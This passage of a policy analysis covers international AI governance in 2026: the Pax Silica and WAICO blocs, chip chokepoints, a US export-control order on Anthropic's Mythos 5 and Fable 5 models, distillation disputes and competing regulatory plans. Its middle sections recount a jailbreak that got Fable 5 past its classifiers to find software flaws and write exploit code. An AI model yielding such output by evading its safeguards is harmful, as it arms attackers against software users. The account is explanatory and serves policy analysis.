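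Nobody has publicly confirmed that the department sent the letter. A week after the leak, the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Washington as "signaling" that membership of both groups might not be possible. Officials may have delivered the same message privately, and a leaked draft can serve as a warning even if it is never sent.

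The letter's obvious target was Kazakhstan, whose AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became one of 29 founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's rival body in Shanghai. In late October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found that Kazakhstan was still the only one of the declaration's 25 signatories to belong to both. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the two partnerships as ongoing. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco signing could be a penalty, but 14 other signatories were absent too.

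The threat, if Washington made it, has not changed Kazakhstan's position. No other country is known to have joined both groups, so the threat may have deterred governments that had joined only one, though many of them probably never meant to join the other.

Carrying out the threat to expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would also have a downside for the United States, because it would push away the kind of mineral supplier the group exists to attract. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactors received, though expulsion would not stop those sales. One Kazakh company, Eurasian Resources Group, also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, which China stopped selling to the United States in 2024.

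### Reasons to join and reasons to hedge

Kazakhstan wants chips most of all. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the planned data centre complex at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, is supposed to hold 100,000 processors, including newer Nvidia models. The country's two main Kazakh-language models build on open-weight models from Meta. China supplies other parts of the country's AI infrastructure, and Kazakhstan has a long-standing policy of dealing with all the large powers rather than aligning with one. President Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. By joining both bodies, Kazakhstan gains a voice in each and gives up little, as long as neither enforces exclusivity.

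But Washington's leverage over those chips comes from export licensing, not Pax Silica. In 2024, a year before the group existed, the first Kazakh supercomputer was held up while the government waited for an American export licence. The United States could refuse the next licence whether or not Kazakhstan was a member.

The EU joined for similar reasons. The Commission said it was taking part on the understanding that a 2025 trade deal guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and planned to ask Washington to confirm that access "without any export restrictions". Under the same deal the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour of joining and wanted a united front towards Washington.

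France was the most sceptical. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that Paris saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, at a time when the EU was trying to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. French officials also feared that the United States would use the group to divide EU members. France had insisted on a consensus rule before joining the nuclear suppliers' talks. This time the EU got assurances about its autonomy, which Washington could easily give because the Declaration contained almost nothing that could infringe that autonomy.

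Membership can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government that has promised only to cooperate can slow or drop such a project without breaking an agreement.

### Which chokepoint holders belong

Pax Silica's members have criteria for what to protect, but they have not agreed whom to refuse or on what conditions to sell, so it is not yet a supplier group. The San Francisco text refers to "hostile actors" without naming any, and no document sets conditions for supplying buyers outside the group.

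The membership only partly fits a supplier group. Six governments hold the most important positions in advanced chip production, and Just Security proposed the same six as founders of a group on chipmaking tools.

| Government | What its firms supply | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, chipmaking tools | Signed at launch | Signed |
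| Japan | Chipmaking tools, materials | Signed at launch | Signed |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Signed at launch | Signed |
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | Covered by the EU's signature | Not among the ten |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for those machines | Covered by the EU's signature | Not among the ten |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Takes part, apparently without signing | Not among the ten |

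The ten San Francisco signatories therefore lack the only maker of EUV machines and the company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. The United States could still restrict much of the supply on its own, because American law reaches foreign goods made with American technology. Several of the other nine are in the group for different reasons. Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have money to invest.

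Taiwan's position is the strangest, because it matters more to AI chips than any other participant except perhaps the United States, yet it is not on the list of signatories. Some governments would hesitate to sign a text beside Taiwan for fear of China's reaction, and leaving it off the list avoids that problem. Its absence may matter little in practice, because Taiwan can coordinate its export licences with Washington directly, but it would be a serious gap if the group began to decide on controls by vote or consensus.

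No government appears to have changed its export law because of Pax Silica. The Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking tools predate it, and the EU explicitly kept its export rules out of the arrangement. Stanciuc reports that the framework is meant to lead members to coordinate their export controls, so this could change once the working groups meet.

Some Indian commentators nevertheless call Pax Silica a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department has consistently presented it as more about AI than semiconductors, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). On present evidence, the commentators are describing something the group might become. Most of the measures its members have discussed would protect their own supplies, above all against another Chinese restriction on rare earths. New mines and refineries outside China would make such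 retaliation less harmful, and governments that fear it less would find it easier to keep their own controls on chips and tools.

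## Can access to the models themselves be controlled?

A developer can within hours cut off every customer's access to a model it runs, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw a model that someone else has copied. Control over machines falls between these two cases. ASML cannot take back a lithography machine it has sold to a Chinese factory, but the machine will eventually fail without spare parts and engineers, so the Dutch government keeps some leverage after the sale.

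### Services and copies

Customers of a closed model receive its answers but not its weights. The developer can cut off their access at once, though they keep any answers they already have, such as a list of software flaws. But someone who has the weights can use the model without the developer.

| How a foreign user gets the model | What the user holds | Can the developer end access later? |
|---|---|---|
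| Public service | Answers, filtered by safeguards | Yes, within hours |
| Structured access | Answers with fewer filters, for approved uses | Yes, for one partner or for all |
| Open-weight release | A complete copy | No |
| Theft of the weights | A complete copy | No |

Export law suits copies of a model better than access to it as a service. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the AI Diffusion framework would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. But a control on weights mainly affects the developer's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix whatever worries the government.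 It doesn't affect ordinary foreign customers, who never receive the weights.

A government that wants to stop foreigners from using a model therefore has to treat the use itself as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that such use was not an export, as it had with rented chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies across the industry relied on BIS's advice when they offered cloud software to foreigners. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

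### The order of 12 June

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026, but only with a limited group of companies and institutions, because it considered the model's ability to find software flaws too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. A small number of partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work, and the public got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. These safeguards include smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

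Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. He cited a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he named China and Russia. It also cites an export control expert who said the department had never before used the emerging technologies power.

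The reported trigger was a "jailbreak" found by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws.

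According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and says they could all write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

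The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. That would explain Lutnick's emphasis on military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but Albergotti's report relies on one unnamed source.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

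### From partial release to lifting

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirement, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

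He dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

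- Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic tells the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

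Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it flags more harmless coding requests. None of these conditions limits which countries Anthropic may serve. The government had, in effect, used an export control to have a product recalled and then repaired.

Christakis thinks the US government had no other tool that would have worked as fast as export control, which was available immediately but applies to foreigners. No American agency can recall an AI model as it might a drug. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, not to stop a product's release.

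The episode left open how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should step in. Anthropic argues that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a standard that treated any narrow one as grounds for withdrawal would halt new releases across the industry. It has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But a scale that developers write and apply themselves is unlikely to satisfy a government that has already distrusted a developer's judgement.

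Officials have not dropped the threat. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the June letter, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic want a codified process, and Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes OpenAI as objecting to government-run access as a "long-term default".

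### Fears of a kill switch

Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

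Allied governments had no more influence than the companies. Britain lobbied for an exemption over a weekend and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The European Union negotiated for weeks over Mythos, received an offer of access in early June and lost it days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

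In France, the member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", and politicians from the far right to the far left treated it as a question of national independence. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees. He says the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and that Americans lost them as completely as Europeans did. The order singled out foreigners because export law does. He still considers nationality a poor test of danger, since the order restricted a security engineer protecting a French hospital but not a criminal with an American passport.

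His argument fits the first two weeks. After 26 June, more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos 5 again while Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access. At that point the order favoured American defenders over allied ones, whatever its original purpose.

Allies can also fear a cut-off without believing that anyone intends one. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and Russia and China developed theirs. The comparison helps explain the European reaction but makes building an alternative look too easy. A navigation system remains useful for decades, while the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each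 year. A European developer that caught up would soon have to pay far more to stay level.

### Structured access for allied defenders

Structured access, which lets approved users run a model without receiving a copy, falls between a public release and a ban. One example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos, whose members use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers discover them. Members include Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

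Glasswing members get a less filtered model because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Both might ask the model to search a program for flaws and show that one is exploitable. A classifier that sees only the request cannot reliably tell who is asking or why, so Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests to be safe. Glasswing checks its users, which partly replaces the filtering used in the public version.

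Before the June order, Anthropic's programme was fairly international. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to the April version. The order gave the American government a say over who could take part. Under the 2 June executive order, officials also work with developers to identify "trusted partners" for early access to new models, so a foreign hospital or bank may now have to satisfy both the company and the American government.

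France tried to get allies included. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron led talks with other leaders and technology executives about access to the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Chatham House warned that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

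The results so far have been uneven. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, a delay that Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts at three months. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated Anthropic's April model and helped test Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although comparable American organisations got access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's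 release only days earlier, so this may have been a one-off decision rather than a policy.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would at least oblige the American government to consult before cutting off access, which it did not do in June. But it would be hard to enforce, because the government can order a developer to stop serving a country and the developer has to obey.

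Restricting a model also makes it more attractive to steal. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China could not try Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Thieves might also find the developers' lists of newly discovered flaws, thousands of them still unrepaired. Structured access therefore depends as much on the developer's security as on its choice of partners.

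### Open-weight models a few months behind

Controls on chipmaking tools need Dutch and Japanese help, but Washington could cut off access to Mythos and Fable on its own. The leading closed models come from American companies, so no ally would have to give up sales to make the cutoff work. China is the outside supplier, and its developers publish many of their best models with open weights. A customer who loses access to an American model can download one of these instead. Replacing withheld supply in this way is called backfill, and each additional copy costs the Chinese developer almost nothing.

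How well access controls work depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He estimated that, as of 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October, reports a longer lag in cyber ability, which had worried Washington in June. The estimates don't conflict, because they use different tests. Neither necessarily shows the gap to the strongest model in existence, since developers also have models they haven't released.

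Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint assessment of an earlier model, Kimi K3, which the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published in July. In one test, an attack on a simulated company network required 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the top American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Another test used 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

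The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so those models would have been less helpful to ordinary customers attempting an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. The April version of Mythos had been the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Three months later, a model that anyone would soon be able to download could also sometimes finish the attack.

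Open-weight models lag closed ones by months, so controlling access to a closed model only delays access to its capabilities. If the lag in cybersecurity stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5 should appear around the turn of the year. Until then, defenders with access to Mythos 5 can look for flaws that most attackers cannot yet find. ENISA spent about half of that lag waiting for access to the model.

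The delay also has to be long enough for repairs. If a defender finds a flaw in June and a software company fixes it in August, an attacker who gets a comparable model in December can't exploit the flaw. But a flaw in hospital equipment that nobody updates for two years will still be there. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If they are right, a longer head start would mostly lengthen the list of known but unrepaired flaws.

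Chip controls still have some effect after the weights are public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A lone hacker is unlikely to own that many, but a company or an intelligence service can easily get them. The controls therefore limit how many copies a buyer can run at once more than whether it can run the model at all.

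Cutting off customers may also strengthen rival suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers who lose American technology will switch to other suppliers' products, even inferior ones, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that many would turn to Chinese models. These buyers would still depend partly on Beijing, which could stop its developers from publishing future models. But they could keep using the models they had already downloaded, which Fable 5's customers could not do in June.

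### The dispute over distillation

A rival can also learn from a closed model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is imperfect, but making it can be much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

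On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers in their terms of service from using the models' answers to build competing products. On its own, it is therefore closer to a breach of contract than to an export offence.

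Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, but the companies may still have broken the terms they agreed to, or hidden who they were to get access.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in getting the credit for its own engineers.

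Stricter checks on customers could considerably lengthen Chinese developers' lag if distillation explains most of their catching up. If their progress comes mainly from their own research, the same checks would gain little time and would inconvenience honest customers.

Filters may already limit what distillers can learn about hacking. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with an attack, its classifiers are meant to pass the request to Opus 4.8, so a distiller would collect the weaker model's answers. Mythos 5 answers such requests more freely, but only vetted partners can use it. These limits could partly explain why open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity than in general ability, although the two estimates may differ only because their methods do.

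General ability is much harder to protect, because developers sell it. Any useful answer a paying customer receives could be used to train another model, and Anthropic cannot take it back by closing the account. To keep Chinese developers out, Anthropic would have to know who its customers are and whom they are buying for. In June, it could not check customers' nationality quickly enough to keep serving Americans.

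## Who should set the rules, and whom does each plan leave out?

Five days after the American licence order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. The company heads wanted the United States to lead in setting international rules for AI. Governments and companies have since proposed several competing plans, which differ mainly over what power the rule-makers would have over developers and whether China would be included.

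### The lunch at Évian

At a closed-door lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that countries should cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. He also called for cooperation on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. This account comes from one anonymous source who spoke to CNBC, and Anthropic declined to comment.

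It isn't clear whether Amodei wanted to exclude China from the whole coalition or only from the chip trade. The Next Web mentions the exclusion only in connection with the chip trade. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), drawing on the same CNBC report, says the executives in general proposed keeping China out of the whole coalition, which it calls "a kind of NATO for AI". The narrower exclusion would leave room for talks with China about bioterrorism.

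Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a more open plan. According to an OpenAI briefing, he called for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", analyses capabilities and risks impartially, and gives nations a place to cooperate. Nothing in that description excludes China. But Altman also set out a tougher version in the Financial Times. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises it, the United States would lead the forum, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

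Altman's forum would only loosely resemble the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency he compares it to. Nearly every state, including China and Russia, belongs to the IAEA, and the agency does not decide who may buy nuclear goods. Altman's forum would be led by the United States and would both check its members and control their supply.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community" (quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). Two anonymous sources told CNBC that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. OpenAI's head of global affairs said other leaders in the room had accepted this too, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

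The lunch produced no commitments. The G7 had already tried to set rules for AI in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to principles and a voluntary code of conduct. Ministers updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at Évian did not mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

### Hassabis's standards body

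Hassabis published a fuller plan on 14 July. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* explains how the AI version would work. Benchmark scores would determine which models count as frontier models. Their developers would share each new model with the standards body 30 days before release. The body would test it for cyber, biological and other threats, and check how well its safeguards held up. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security matters. Developers would also be expected to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

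Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), Hassabis also wants the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

Hassabis is much vaguer about other countries. He calls the American effort "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and hopes it will lead to an international consensus on the most serious risks, with everyone able to benefit from AI. ITPro points out that he gives foreign companies only one reason to submit their models, which is access to the American market. His plan would not formally exclude Chinese developers, but they would have to hand unreleased models to a body that works with American national security agencies, and few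 would do that willingly.

Among Hassabis's competitors, Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the plan, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Amodei wants a stronger regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day. So the companies agree that the United States should lead but disagree about how much power to give the government.

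*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. A compulsory version would be a considerable change, because the executive order of 2 June, which created the voluntary 30-day preview, expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI already have agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Hassabis's body would begin by formalising testing that the biggest companies already accept.

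### The September Call and the Paris declaration

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that did not assume American leadership. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at its launch. The signatories say that AI must remain under human control, and they call for three steps:

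- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- United Nations members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain "capability thresholds".

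The Call's wording is weaker than its title suggests. Only a law can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass one. Agreeing to "explore" the institution also doesn't commit anyone to creating it. But the Call excludes no rival, because it addresses all UN members and any country's leader may endorse it.

Several of the governments that matter most had not signed the Dutch government's call to control frontier AI by 22 September, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Of the six governments with the most important positions in chip production, only Germany and the Netherlands had signed. Kazakhstan, which already belonged to both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation, also signed.

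The American absence was deliberate. That same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to try another route, brokering a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia.

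Some of the Call's signatories went further in November, this time with developers. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

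This declaration is the most concrete joint text that American developers and foreign governments have signed since Évian. Its main weakness is its reference to national authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and the US government has so far made testing voluntary, so the promise adds little to their obligations at home. Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories, but they can still sign.

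### Carney's technology stability board

Carney has proposed a permanent body. In September he said that a "technology stability" organisation similar to the Financial Stability Board would make sense, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety* (2026). He chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts and talked about AI safety with other G20 countries. Solomon said the new board would evaluate models before their release.

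The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members, which include the United States, China and Russia, agree on standards and review one another's progress. They have no treaty, and each country enforces the standards on its own banks. An AI body built the same way would include rival states but could not compel them to follow its standards.

Solomon's board would need more power than the Financial Stability Board, which does not inspect banks. His board would examine models, presumably including their dangerous capabilities, and American developers and agencies would be reluctant to let Chinese officials see the results. Carney and Solomon have not said publicly whether China would be a full member, or whether a developer could release a model that the board had judged unsafe.

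Carney has kept both possibilities open. He reportedly accepted American leadership in June, then discussed AI with President Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November. The Canadian summary of that meeting mentions closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The next day he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", as reported in Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

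Canada has been less definite about its own role. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer systems (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). On 3 December he was still urging governments to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

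### China's organisation and its principles

Of these plans, only China's has produced a new international organisation, the Shanghai-based WAICO. Tanner and colleagues report that Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, President Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Pacific economies, and its 29 founders signed the agreement a year after the proposal. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. China's economic planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

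The principles go back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies or coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. China supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations and wants developing countries to have more say. The initiative also calls for testing according to risk and for AI to stay under human control, which is close to what the signatories of the September Call want.

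The principle of equal rights would suit China, because any state that accepted it would find it hard to defend the American chip controls. China doesn't apply the principle consistently itself, since it requires export licences for rare earths. But the offer of equal rights appeals to many governments for their own reasons. The organisers of the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. A plan that mainly offers tests and restrictions gives a country without computing power little of what it wants.

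WAICO is also separate from the UN, although China insists on the UN's central role. After the Évian lunch, China called for an organisation open to all countries. So far, WAICO's members are mostly states outside the American-led groups, and the reported American demand that countries choose sides gives others a reason to stay out. Tanner and colleagues describe nothing that would let WAICO test a model or stop its release.

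### Speed and secrecy among allies

Advocates of an alliance of democracies expect it to agree quickly and keep secrets, but the Évian lunch gives little reason to expect speed. The G7 members already cooperate closely, yet they agreed on nothing binding, and France and the EU have regulatory plans that don't depend on American leadership. By contrast, the nuclear suppliers of 1975, including the Soviet Union, agreed on guidelines within seven months of their first meeting. The number of members and the narrowness of the task may matter more than a shared political system.

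The argument about secrecy is much stronger. Nguyen and colleagues observe that tests of frontier models would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. A body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and each extra member would give them another way in.

However, a standards body could keep its secrets without excluding a rival entirely. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings openly, giving detailed findings only to the developer concerned, and classifying dangerous technical details. China could help write the public standards and see the ratings without seeing a working attack. So the need for secrecy justifies a closed inner group but is a weaker reason for keeping China out of the whole body.

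### Developers the alliance cannot bind

Critics reply that an alliance without China cannot bind Chinese developers, whose best models are only months behind. A Chinese company could skip Hassabis's tests, publish a dangerous model with open weights, and let people in member countries download it.

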